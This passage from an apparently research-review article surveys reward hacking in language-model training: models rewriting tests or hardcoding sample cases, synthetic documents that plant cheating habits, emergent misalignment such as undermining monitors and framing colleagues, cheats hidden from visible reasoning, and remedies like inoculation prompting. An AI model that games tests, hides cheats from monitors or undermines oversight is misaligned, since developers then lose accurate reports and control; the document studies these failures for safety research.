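The teacher's 1.2% was an accident, so Khan and colleagues also deliberately varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed. One percent was enough for a model to pick up cheating that came back during RL. This fits Cen and colleagues' finding that the exact amount of a habit in the data mattered little.

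One percent proved harmful, and the experiment gives no reason to treat half a percent as safe. Because the dataset size was fixed, the experiment also can't show whether the harm depends on the share of cheating examples or their number. In a dataset of 1.56 million examples, the same 190 or so cheats would make up only 0.012%. A developer could ignore them if only the share mattered, but the larger dataset would offer no protection if the number mattered, as it did in the study that found a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor.

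### The students copied the teacher's way of cheating

Models that learned to cheat by RL alone tended to alter the puzzle, while those that had seen the teacher's cheats during SFT rewrote the test.

On the puzzle with the target 57, for example, Qwen2.5-3B, trained by RL alone, tried a few combinations, got 175 from one of them, and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with SFT and RL, also tried a few combinations. When it found no solution, it replaced the test with one that accepts anything and left the answer blank, and it described this openly in its reasoning.

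The difference is evidence about where the habit came from, because RL rewarded both kinds of cheating equally and the reward alone doesn't explain why the fine-tuned models settled on one. An investigator who finds a model cheating in an unusual way could search the fine-tuning data for the same method. Finding it there would suggest that the model learned it from the data, while not finding it would suggest that RL found the method by itself. This is a rule of thumb based on a few models and one game, and a common kind of cheating could have more than one origin.

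### The spread to other programming problems

Khan and colleagues then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems not used in training. The models were again given the test file, with a few sample cases. Most of the cheating now took the form of programs that checked for the sample cases and returned the expected results without doing the calculation. One program that should have calculated a total from any list of numbers returned the expected totals for the two lists in the tests and zero for everything else.

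The table gives the percentage of cheats among the answers that passed the visible tests. The last column shows results on LeetCodeDataset, a harder set of problems.

| Model | HumanEval, earlier stage | HumanEval, after RL | LeetCodeDataset, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 (original model) | 38 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4 (original model) | 41 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 (after SFT) | 17 | 10 |

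The Qwen3-8B result is the most worrying for anyone who tests models between SFT and RL. The model showed almost no cheating on HumanEval after SFT, but RL on number puzzles then raised the rate to 17%.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, since they cheated differently on the two tasks. That is plausible, but the tasks were also alike. In both, the model received a solution file and a test file, had to return both, and was told that only passing the tests would count. This shared format may partly explain why the cheating spread from puzzles to Python. A stricter experiment would have hidden the tests or asked for something other than a program.

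Cheating is also harder to measure on HumanEval than on the puzzles, where checking a sum is enough to detect it. A program can pass the visible tests and fail others because of an honest mistake. Khan and colleagues used a language model to separate cheats from mistakes, and it agreed with human annotators on 75% to 96% of the HumanEval answers, depending on the model tested. The rate also counts only answers that passed, so it rises when a model gets worse at solving problems honestly, even if it cheats no more often. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a rise from 3% to 38%. Penalising cheating on the puzzles also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate to 15% on HumanEval and 3% on LeetCodeDataset, so the RL on puzzles must have contributed to cheating on these benchmarks.

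### Four remedies compared

Khan and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B: removing the cheating examples before SFT, reducing the reward when cheating was detected, forbidding cheating in the prompt, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed in that setting.

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles solved honestly | What the developer needs |
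|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples | Near zero throughout RL | About 78%, the best result | An exact check of correctness, used once before SFT |
| Reward penalty | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving | A way to detect tampering throughout RL |
| Mild prohibition | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Levelled off near 40% | Knowledge of what to prohibit |
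| Strict prohibition | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Fell to zero | Knowledge of what to prohibit |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% in training, almost none once the permission was gone | Fell early, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the loophole |

Under the strict prohibition, the model doesn't cheat, but it doesn't solve any puzzles either. A developer who looked only at the cheating column might choose this prohibition even though it is useless. It isn't clear why the model's performance collapsed. Perhaps the prohibition stopped the cheating before the model had relearned to solve puzzles, so most groups of rollouts earned no reward and gave the model nothing to learn from.

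Prohibitions have also done worse at preventing cheating in other studies. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta described several ways of cheating in a coding model's prompt and forbade the model to use them. This delayed and reduced cheating during RL but did not prevent it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a similarly small effect on large commercial models. Adding a rule to the prompt lowered the overall cheating rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, though the effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while the rate for DeepSeek's model rose.

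Inoculation prompting worked well here in one respect, because removing the permission to cheat eliminated nearly all of the cheating. *Steering RL Training* found the method much less reliable. Some runs ended with little cheating and others with almost constant cheating, and the wording that protected best also reduced programming performance the most.

The advantage of clean data was that RL never began reinforcing the cheating. The other remedies had to work against a model that already knew how to cheat and could earn reward by doing so. After cleaning, cheating was presumably so rare in the rollouts that training had almost none of it to reinforce, and solving the puzzle was the only common way to earn the point.

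But cleaning the data was likely to look most effective on Qwen2.5-7B, because that model didn't cheat under RL alone. Qwen2.5-3B did cheat under RL alone, so clean examples might only have delayed its cheating. Developers can't tell in advance which kind of model they have, so they would be wise to clean the data and still watch the rollouts.

### What a penalty does within a group

In the penalty runs, an honest solution scored one point, a failure scored zero, and a cheat scored 1 − *p*, with *p* set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Cheating still scored higher than failing honestly, so it isn't obvious that such a penalty should work at all.

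It can work because GRPO compares each rollout with its group. Suppose that a share *c* of the rollouts cheat successfully, and that a share *q* of the remaining, honest attempts succeed. Then

mean reward = (1 − *c*) × *q* + *c* × (1 − *p*)

A cheat gets a negative advantage when 1 − *p* is less than this mean. Rearranging the inequality removes *c* and leaves

*q* > 1 − *p*

At a penalty of 0.25, training discourages cheating only on puzzles where honest attempts succeed more than 75% of the time. At 0.75, that threshold drops to 25%. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. It may also explain why even the smallest penalty had some effect, since a model trained on clean data could solve about 78% of the puzzles.

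The condition is hardest to meet on the puzzles where cheating is most tempting. If every honest attempt in a group fails, a cheat is still the best rollout, however small its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the penalty, because shrinking all the rewards in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. A cheat with a reward of 0.25 is reinforced as strongly as one with a reward of 1. Only a penalty of 1 avoids this, because a cheat then gets no more reward than a failure.

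Khan and colleagues avoided a penalty of 1 because they saw it as equivalent to training on the true reward, which would require an exact check of every rollout. This objection is weak in their game, where every cheat involved editing something the model should have left alone. They point out that a simple file comparison would catch such edits, and the same comparison could have supported a penalty of 1. The objection is serious in other settings, because a detector makes mistakes and a full penalty for a false alarm cancels the reward for honest work.

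According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers used a language model to inspect submissions that passed the tests, and withheld the whole reward from those it classified as successful cheats. They also ran the tests in a separate environment, so that a model could not carry its changes into the grading, and removed traces of the reference solution from the files the model could see.

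Detection errors can make a penalty ineffective. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution kept cheating at about 0% when the labels were exact. When the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong, one of three runs learned to cheat. Undetected cheats had kept the average reward for cheating above the group's average, so the condition above still held. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a larger follow-up with ten runs per setting, found that penalties based on realistic detectors prevented cheating far less well than those based on exact labels, and that models cheated less when the training problems were easier. The second finding would be expected from the inequality, because easier problems raise *q*.

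### Cleaning data without an exact check

Khan and colleagues could remove every cheating example because they could check each Countdown answer with arithmetic. Few tasks are that easy to check. The phone company would have to decide whether each customer needed the plan, and the transcript alone might not show this. It could compare the customer's usage over the following six months with the old allowance. This would be slow, but the company would only have to do it once for its 3,000 conversations, whereas RL produces new conversations at every step.

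A cheaper substitute is to have a language model read the examples, but how well it detects cheating depends on how blatant the cheating is. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that such a judge was highly effective at finding unambiguous cheats in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added very little. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the developers tuned a judge on a small sample until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set. A rewritten test is closer to the first case, while a salesperson's slightly misleading remark about coverage is closer to the second. A company that checked its judge only on the examples used to tune it would probably overestimate its accuracy.

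An imperfect judge is more useful for cleaning data than for scoring rollouts. Suppose it catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Applied to the teacher's 15,600 answers, it would leave nine or ten cheats, about 0.06% of what remained, and discard some 770 good answers, which a developer could easily spare. The examples also stay fixed while the judge reads them, whereas during RL, training keeps changing the model, partly in response to the judge's mistakes. Khan and colleagues showed only that 1% is too much, so 0.06% may still be too much.

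Training a model only on honest answers may still teach it to cheat if those answers contain reasoning about passing tests. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems under instructions that encouraged cheating. They kept only the honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and trained the model on them without the instructions. It then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. About half of the honest solutions mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. GPT-4.1, which cheated a lot before training, cheated less after training on the same data, so the effect depends on the starting model. The researchers don't think the effect explains why today's leading models cheat. It is still a reason to record the instructions given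 to a model that produces training data, and to read its reasoning as well as its final answers.

### How far the result carries

The most direct objection is that a developer could have kept the model away from the test. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a similar loophole, describes it as a device for making cheating visible, and says that restricting permissions would generally be easier than correcting the model. Khan and colleagues reply that models have had access to both a program and its tests in real RL training, and they too recommend making the tests read-only. In their game, the grader would also have to keep its own copy of the numbers and the target. But developers can only close loopholes they know about, and read-only tests would not have stopped the models from memorising the sample cases in HumanEval.

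The models may have been following confusing instructions rather than cheating. The prompt told them to return edited versions of both files and to make the test pass, which a literal reader might take as permission. *Steering RL Training* tested this possibility for its own loophole. The trained model cheated about 21% of the time when the prompt explained what the grading function was supposed to do, compared with 79% under the shorter wording. The 21% figure comes from a single run, but some of the behaviour in experiments like these may come from vague instructions. In Countdown-Code's run on clean data, the model hardly cheated under the same instructions, which limits how much the wording can explain there.

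Users of Llama-3.1-8B can't rely on its resistance, because Hu and colleagues got it to cheat on programming tasks by first training it on documents about the testing environment and then applying RL. Its reasoning almost always hid or disguised the cheat. Qwen2.5-7B was much easier to catch because it announced that it would override the test, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only overt cheating within a single answer. An agent that works for hours could spread a cheat over many steps that each look reasonable, and a file comparison and a quick reading could both miss it.

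All the student models were small, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a model hundreds of times larger. Large models do cheat. In *BAITBENCH*, seven agents built on current commercial and open models cheated in 57% of their runs on machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut. One percent of bad examples might add little to such a model's cheating, but the result may matter more for students trained on its outputs. The teacher in Countdown-Code cheated rarely, and cheats made up 1.2% of the examples left after filtering. A teacher that took the shortcut in half of its attempts would leave far more, because the outcome filter would keep every cheat that worked.

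No one in this case wanted a model that cheats. The teacher cheated unprompted, the filter was standard, and the students did not need a hidden goal to learn from the teacher's cheats. Someone who wanted to plant the habit could choose examples that are harder to recognise than a rewritten test. An exact check of the final answers would catch those examples only if the answers were wrong.

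## Synthetic documents about cheating, followed by RL

The cheating in Countdown-Code spread from number puzzles to Python problems, but it was still cheating on tests. A more serious worry is that a model rewarded for cheating might also start misbehaving in ways nobody rewarded, such as deceiving the people it works for. At the phone company, an assistant that had learned to push expensive plans might start hiding complaints from its supervisors.

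Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad behaviour. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that conflict with those of its developers and users. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which SFT on insecure code led models to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment fitted the training examples better than misalignment confined to one subject, and was harder to disrupt.

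In a 2025 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. They also found that inoculation prompting prevented most of this. Two follow-up studies from 2026 tested whether RL that rewards cheating has the same effect on open models.

### Planting with documents

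Both studies used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A language model writes thousands of articles, papers and posts that all assume some fact or opinion is true, and another model then trains on them. As in pretraining, the model only learns to predict the text. The documents contain no examples of an assistant showing a bad habit, so SDF can plant knowledge of the habit, or a favourable attitude towards it, without any examples that a filter could catch.

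The phone company would be doing something similar if it trained its model on thirty years of sales manuals and trade magazines before collecting any conversations. Even if none of the 3,000 conversations contained hard selling, the model would already have learned a great deal about it from those texts.

### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether the Anthropic result would hold for models and training tools that outsiders can examine. They considered the scenario realistic because documents about reward hacking could easily end up in a developer's pretraining data, and may already have.

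Golechha and colleagues used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. They trained each model on about 70,000 documents describing three ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. The documents did not particularly emphasize whether cheating goes with bad character. After a short round of SFT on ordinary instructions, the models went through RL on difficult programming problems where all three cheats worked. The prompts did not mention the cheats. The researchers ran the RL twice for each model.

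Before RL, the models had learned about cheating from the documents but did not cheat much. They mentioned one of the three cheats in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On programming problems without hints, the trained models cheated extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

RL turned this knowledge into a habit in both Olmo models, in both runs, but only after Golechha and colleagues made the rollouts more varied, probably because cheating was at first so rare that most groups of rollouts contained no example of it. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents, although both learned to cheat in other runs, where the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them. The Olmo models were trained on the documents before any post-training, whereas OpenAI had already finished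 post-training the GPT-OSS models, so the experiment can't show whether this or some other difference between the two families explains the results.

Golechha and colleagues then tested the models that cheated for broader misalignment. Two tests consisted of questions. The other two put the model in a fictional workplace where it could undermine a system for monitoring it or frame a colleague for its own benefit. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses.

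| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Undermining a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

The model that framed a colleague in 65% of attempts answered nearly all the questions acceptably, so someone who tested it only in conversation would have noticed little wrong. The two runs of Olmo 7B used the same documents and the same RL but differed by 26 points on the colleague test.

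RL can change a model even when it learns no cheats, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the RL with the loopholes closed. The cheating Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its honest counterpart. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, which had the most striking scores, because its honest version had also become somewhat misaligned. The Olmo 7B results are therefore weaker evidence that cheating caused the misalignment.

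The documents caused some of the misalignment before any RL, significantly raising the overall misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but not those of the two smaller models. In another set of runs, set up by mistake, models trained on the documents were also given a prompt describing the cheats. All four models learned to cheat, but misalignment rose in three and fell in GPT-OSS-120B.

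Golechha and colleagues suggest that the spread was so uneven because three cheats are easy to memorise. The models may have learned three tricks rather than a general willingness to exploit the reward. Open models may also associate cheating less strongly with immorality, or have a less consistent character for training to corrupt. Golechha and colleagues also found that SFT on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment, raised Olmo 32B's overall score by only about four percentage points, so that model may just be less susceptible than others.

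Stricter grading probably lowered the scores too. The original graders had counted gibberish and confusion as bad intentions, so Golechha and colleagues switched to a grader that counted only clear cases, and dropped two of the original tests.

### Honest reasoning followed by a cheat

Golechha and colleagues also noticed that monitoring RL by reading the model's reasoning can miss cheating. In runs with a larger KL penalty, the models often reasoned as if trying to solve the problem, then cheated in the answer. With no penalty, they more often wrote openly about cheating and scored higher for misalignment. The researchers base this on only a few runs and don't claim that the penalty caused the difference.

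The KL penalty might lead a model to cheat without showing it in its reasoning. The penalty adds up over all the tokens in a rollout, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the cheat. A model can earn the reward by changing only its final answer, and it incurs a smaller penalty if its reasoning stays close to the reference model's. The model need not intend to hide anything, but the cheat would still be missing from its reasoning, so developers have good reason to check what a model does in a rollout as well as what it says.

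### RL without documents

In a separate experiment, other researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 using only RL, with no synthetic documents, on a wide range of programming tasks that required many different cheats. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS-120B often wrote that it intended to. The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, mainly ones that resembled the training tasks.

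The cheating did not lead to worse behaviour. Scores on the broader misalignment tests stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. The researchers also tried to provoke emergent misalignment by adding prompts that condemned cheating while still rewarding it. The models kept cheating, and their scores on the other tests hardly changed.

Both models could become broadly misaligned, as they had after SFT on bad examples. The researchers' best guess is that RL taught them a collection of techniques rather than a general disposition. The missing documents may also have mattered, but they can't be the whole explanation, because some models have become misaligned after RL without them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) cites work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which GRPO made open models more misaligned than SFT on the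 same number of samples. GRPO needed a short warm-up first because there was too little to reinforce at the start.

Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore produce a model that habitually cheats but otherwise behaves normally. This outcome may be more common than it appears in published work, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that found no wider change in behavior.

### Documents that present cheating as acceptable

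Emergent misalignment may occur because a model has learned from human texts to associate cheating with bad character. If so, training the model on documents that present cheating as acceptable might weaken the association and keep a model that learns to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways. Jose and Stastny tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* in September 2026. If this worked, a developer could protect a model against later training by somebody else, such as a customer who downloads the weights and rewards the wrong behavior.

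The researchers generated about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents. They then trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would normally fail. This made the incentive to cheat about as strong as possible. The prompt described the available cheats in every run, whether or not the model had been trained on the documents.

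The model's answers suggested that it had accepted the documents' message. It described reward hacking favourably when asked and applied the same view to related tasks. It was also more likely than the original model to stick to this view when debating another model, and to approve of its own cheating.

Models trained on the documents also learned to cheat sooner and more reliably than those that weren't. Nearly every run with the documents was cheating after 10 to 15 training steps. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time, with or without the documents. Starting earlier did not give models much more training in cheating, however, because a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all cheat successfully.

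But the documents did not prevent the damage from spreading. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures of misalignment into one score, eight from Petri, an automated auditor, and two from workplace tests like those of Golechha and colleagues. The four cheating runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the probability that the four runs with documents would have the four highest scores is 1/126, or about 0.008, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine. The score averages several kinds of rating, so 0.5 does not mean that a model misbehaved half of the time.

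Part of this gap existed before RL. Training on the documents alone raised the score on the test of undermining a monitor from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten measures. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why this happened, and they note that critics have called the scenario unrealistic. They therefore recalculated the scores without that test.

| Model | Before RL | After RL that rewarded cheating | Increase |
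|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The two models now start close together, and the increase during RL is about four times as large with the documents. When the researchers closed the loopholes, RL took the model with documents only to 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to cheat rather than from RL in general. With this test left out, cheating had rather little effect on the model without documents.

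Jose and Stastny planted approval of cheating to make the model safer, but RL then produced more misalignment than it would have otherwise. They suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to weaken. The new text was only about 200 million tokens, compared with hundreds of billions or trillions in pretraining, and SDF may be better at creating associations than at overriding old ones. It did have a lasting effect when they used it to link cheating with an unrelated style of ethical reasoning.

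The content of the documents may also explain the result. The sample that Jose and Stastny published praises AI systems that find loopholes and report them to their developers. RL rewarded cheating whether or not the model reported it, so the documents may have excused a more honest practice than the one the model learned. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific cheats in their tasks might have worked better. They also tested only one model and one set of tasks, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

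Even so, the result suggests that checking a model by asking its opinions can miss how it will respond to further training. A test between the two training steps would have found that the model had a consistent and apparently harmless view of cheating, but it would not have shown that the next round of RL would do more damage to this model than to the original.

### How inoculation prompting works

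In inoculation prompting, one of the remedies tried in Countdown-Code, the developer puts a similar message in the training prompt and removes this permission after training. Anthropic's summary of the method presents it as an option when better oversight would be too difficult or expensive.

Tan and colleagues give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

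A rough calculation shows how the same thing could happen with cheating. Treat each cheat as evidence about what sort of character the model is supposed to be:

odds of a bad character after the cheat = odds before × (chance that a bad character cheats / chance that a good one cheats)

Suppose the odds of a bad character start at 1 to 99. Without permission, a bad character might cheat half of the time and a good one 1% of the time. One act of cheating then multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of a bad character from 1% to about 34%. With permission, cheating is a way of following instructions, so a good character might cheat 75% of the time and a bad one 90%. Cheating then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability stays near 1%. The numbers are invented and models don't literally carry out this calculation, but it illustrates why the same rewarded answer could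 have different effects under different prompts.

Jose and Stastny's results fit this account. With an inoculation prompt, Llama-3.3-70B still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. The method also helped the model trained on the documents, although one of the two inoculation prompts worked unreliably on it. Permission in the prompt worked where training on 56,000 documents had not, perhaps because the permission was in the model's context every time it produced a cheat.

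### Why inoculation failed to show a benefit in the first study

Golechha and colleagues had also tried inoculation prompting on Olmo 7B, without training it on the documents. They compared six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to cheat to a statement that cheating is misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all of them. On the two workplace tests, misalignment was highest with the inoculation prompts, although the method is meant to reduce it. Jose and Stastny summarise these results as showing no measurable benefit.

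This is weak evidence against the method, because Golechha and colleagues ran each version only once. Their two otherwise identical runs of Olmo 7B with documents scored 65% and 39% on the colleague test, so one run per prompt isn't enough to separate a prompt's effect from chance. There was also little misalignment to prevent. In a comparable run, Olmo 7B scored 18% on the colleague test and between 2% and 3.5% on the other three. The inoculation runs also used a KL penalty, and the researchers later expected somewhat more misalignment without one.

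The models might also respond differently to the prompts. According to *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* (2026), inoculation prompting works best when the prompt reliably brings out the unwanted behaviour, and it works less well on models that have not learned to follow instructions. Olmo 7B's size alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, since in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models of about the same size.

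The prompt's wording can also matter. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026), Jose used SFT to train models on subtle, realistic cheats. A prompt that simply permitted cheating did not prevent the spread, and the one that finally worked was close to the instructions used to generate the examples. Writing such a prompt would require knowing exactly what the bad examples contain, and a developer who knew that could probably remove them instead.

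*Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general inoculation prompts have worked well in RL, whereas SFT has needed specific ones. In SFT, the examples often come from another model, and a general prompt may not account for everything they contain. In RL, the model writes its own rollouts after reading the prompt, so the prompt's permission to cheat is more likely to have led to the cheating. This could explain why a short prompt was enough for Jose and Stastny, but not why it had no measurable effect for Golechha and colleagues, who also used RL. The single runs and the low starting level of misalignment are more convincing reasons for that result.

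### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

A model may also pass a test after inoculation only because the test prompt looks different from the training prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) added fixed but irrelevant sentences to training prompts, such as a fact about a planet. In some experiments, the trained models also showed less of the unwanted behaviour when the sentence was removed. They had learned to show the behaviour mainly when the sentence was present.

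This objection is weaker against Jose and Stastny. Their models without inoculation also trained with a fixed prompt, the one describing the cheats, and they became more misaligned anyway. The familiar prompt disappeared for both groups, so its disappearance can't easily explain the difference between them.

The behaviour might still return if a user's prompt happens to resemble the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues repeatedly found this effect after SFT, and it is much like a backdoor planted by accident. Some inoculated models behaved well under ordinary prompts but badly under prompts that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt, including some that meant the opposite.

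Training on a model's own answers reduced the problem. With the exact inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each training answer lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These results are encouraging because RL usually trains a model on its own answers and reasoning, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test RL itself. They report that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting in training Claude, so whether the results hold for RL matters in practice.

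Suppressing a bad behavior doesn't necessarily produce the desired one either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) studied models that agree with users' false claims and found that inoculated models rarely gave the correct answer.

The phone company could try the method by telling its model, during RL only, that it is in a sales exercise where hard selling is allowed. If this worked, the assistant would be less likely to start hiding complaints. But a branch manager might later add an instruction to sell with confidence. That instruction is similar enough to the training prompt that it could bring back the old behaviour. The company would do well to test the assistant with similar instructions, including ones not to pressure anybody.

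## The same steps used to plant good values

The phone company could try to make its assistant honest before RL, instead of permitting hard selling during it. It might train the model on thousands of articles about salespeople who talk customers out of plans they don't need, and hope that the model stays honest through RL. AI developers do something similar with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). When they use it between pretraining and post-training to give a model good values, they call it alignment midtraining.

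Their experiments are also evidence about harmful values, because training on documents works the same way for good and bad values. If planted good values fade during later training, planted bad ones might too. The main complication is that a reward can favour one kind of value over the other.

### Linking one trait to another

Fine-tuning examples often don't show why the assistant acted as it did. If every customer in the phone company's data really needed the expensive plan, a model could learn either to give good advice or to sell expensive plans. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues used documents to influence which lesson a model draws from later examples. According to Jose and Stastny, the documents linked unrelated traits, such as certain cheese preferences and pro-American values, so that training the model in one could bring out the other.

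Jose and Stastny found the same effect with RL. Their documents approving of cheating had failed to prevent wider misalignment, so they tried a link the model had no reason to resist, between cheating and consequentialist ethics, which judges an action by its results. They generated about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that cheat on their tasks also prefer this kind of ethics. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on the documents, used RL to reward it for cheating, and then gave it moral questions. They also tested the original model, a model that had only read the documents, and models that had only gone through the RL. Only the combination of documents and RL made consequentialist reasoning substantially more common.

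A tester who examined this model between the two steps would have found nothing unusual, even if they had asked exactly the right moral questions. The documents had changed what the model would learn from a later reward. Similarly, if the phone company's trade magazines often said that pushy salespeople also hide complaints, a reward for upgrades might bring out both habits.

This fits Jose and Stastny's view that SDF creates new associations more easily than it overrides old ones, though they acknowledge this distinction is a simplification. Their documents approving of cheating also differed from these in how specific they were and how broad an idea they were meant to change.

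### A few contrary examples can undo the planting

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that spreads the work fairly and ignores price. Another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The models were trained on one set or the other, then went through SFT on 8,192 assignments. In nearly all of these, the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. The researchers then tested the models on assignments where it was not.

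| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples only | Followed it after 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest price | 92% | 46% |

The results in the first column confirm that documents can determine which motive models prefer when the examples fit both motives. But replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the other motive reversed the models' preference. These models have about 110 billion parameters and had trained on 190 million tokens of documents.

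A rough calculation, like the earlier one about good and bad characters, suggests why so few examples could matter. Treat each example as evidence about which motive the model should adopt:

odds of the price motive after SFT = odds before × (chance of the examples under the price motive / chance under the charter)

An ambiguous example is equally likely under both motives, so it multiplies the odds by one, and 8,028 of them change nothing. If each contrary example is twice as likely under the price motive, ten of them multiply the odds in its favor by 1,024, enough to overturn a strong initial belief in the charter. Real models are less responsive, since the charter model still followed the charter 13% of the time after 164 such examples. But the calculation suggests that examples matter mainly when they are more likely under one motive than the other.

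The same reasoning applies to removing a bad habit. Adding thousands of polite conversations in which customers buy the plan they need would do little to reduce pushiness, because a pushy assistant would have made the same sales. The phone company would do better to add conversations in which a customer asks for the expensive plan and the assistant explains that the cheap one is enough.

The change was also hard to notice in conversation. The answers of the charter model with contrary examples still showed knowledge of the charter and favored following rules over making a profit, about as often as those of the model without contrary examples. But its choice of crew now depended on price, and it abandoned the charter more often as the charter's crew became more expensive.

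Baines and colleagues also replaced SFT with GRPO on the ambiguous assignments, using a smaller model. With SFT, reading the charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points over a model that hadn't read them. With RL and no written reasoning, the difference was only eight points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew. The reward had favoured neither motive, so perhaps RL led the model to pick the cheapest crew because comparing prices is easier than applying a set of rules.

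Most of these results come from one run per setting in a single invented world, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. But they found a similar weakness with an invented programming language. Models that read about eight of its rules and then practised four got better at those four and worse at the other four.

### Good and bad documents, side by side

The charter and the profit motive are both fairly benign. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues generated stories, news features and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. Models trained on this material shifted toward the behaviour it depicted, and the effect lasted through post-training.

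Korbak and colleagues then tried the same documents on a larger pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on 230,000 about misbehaving ones, and gave a third neither set. They then put all three through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

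On multiple-choice questions about situations much like those in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and they shrank further on questions taken from a textbook. In seven tests of conversation, the two models trained on documents scored about the same on five, and each scored higher on one of the other two. When the models worked as agents with a chance to cheat or deceive, all three had similar average scores.

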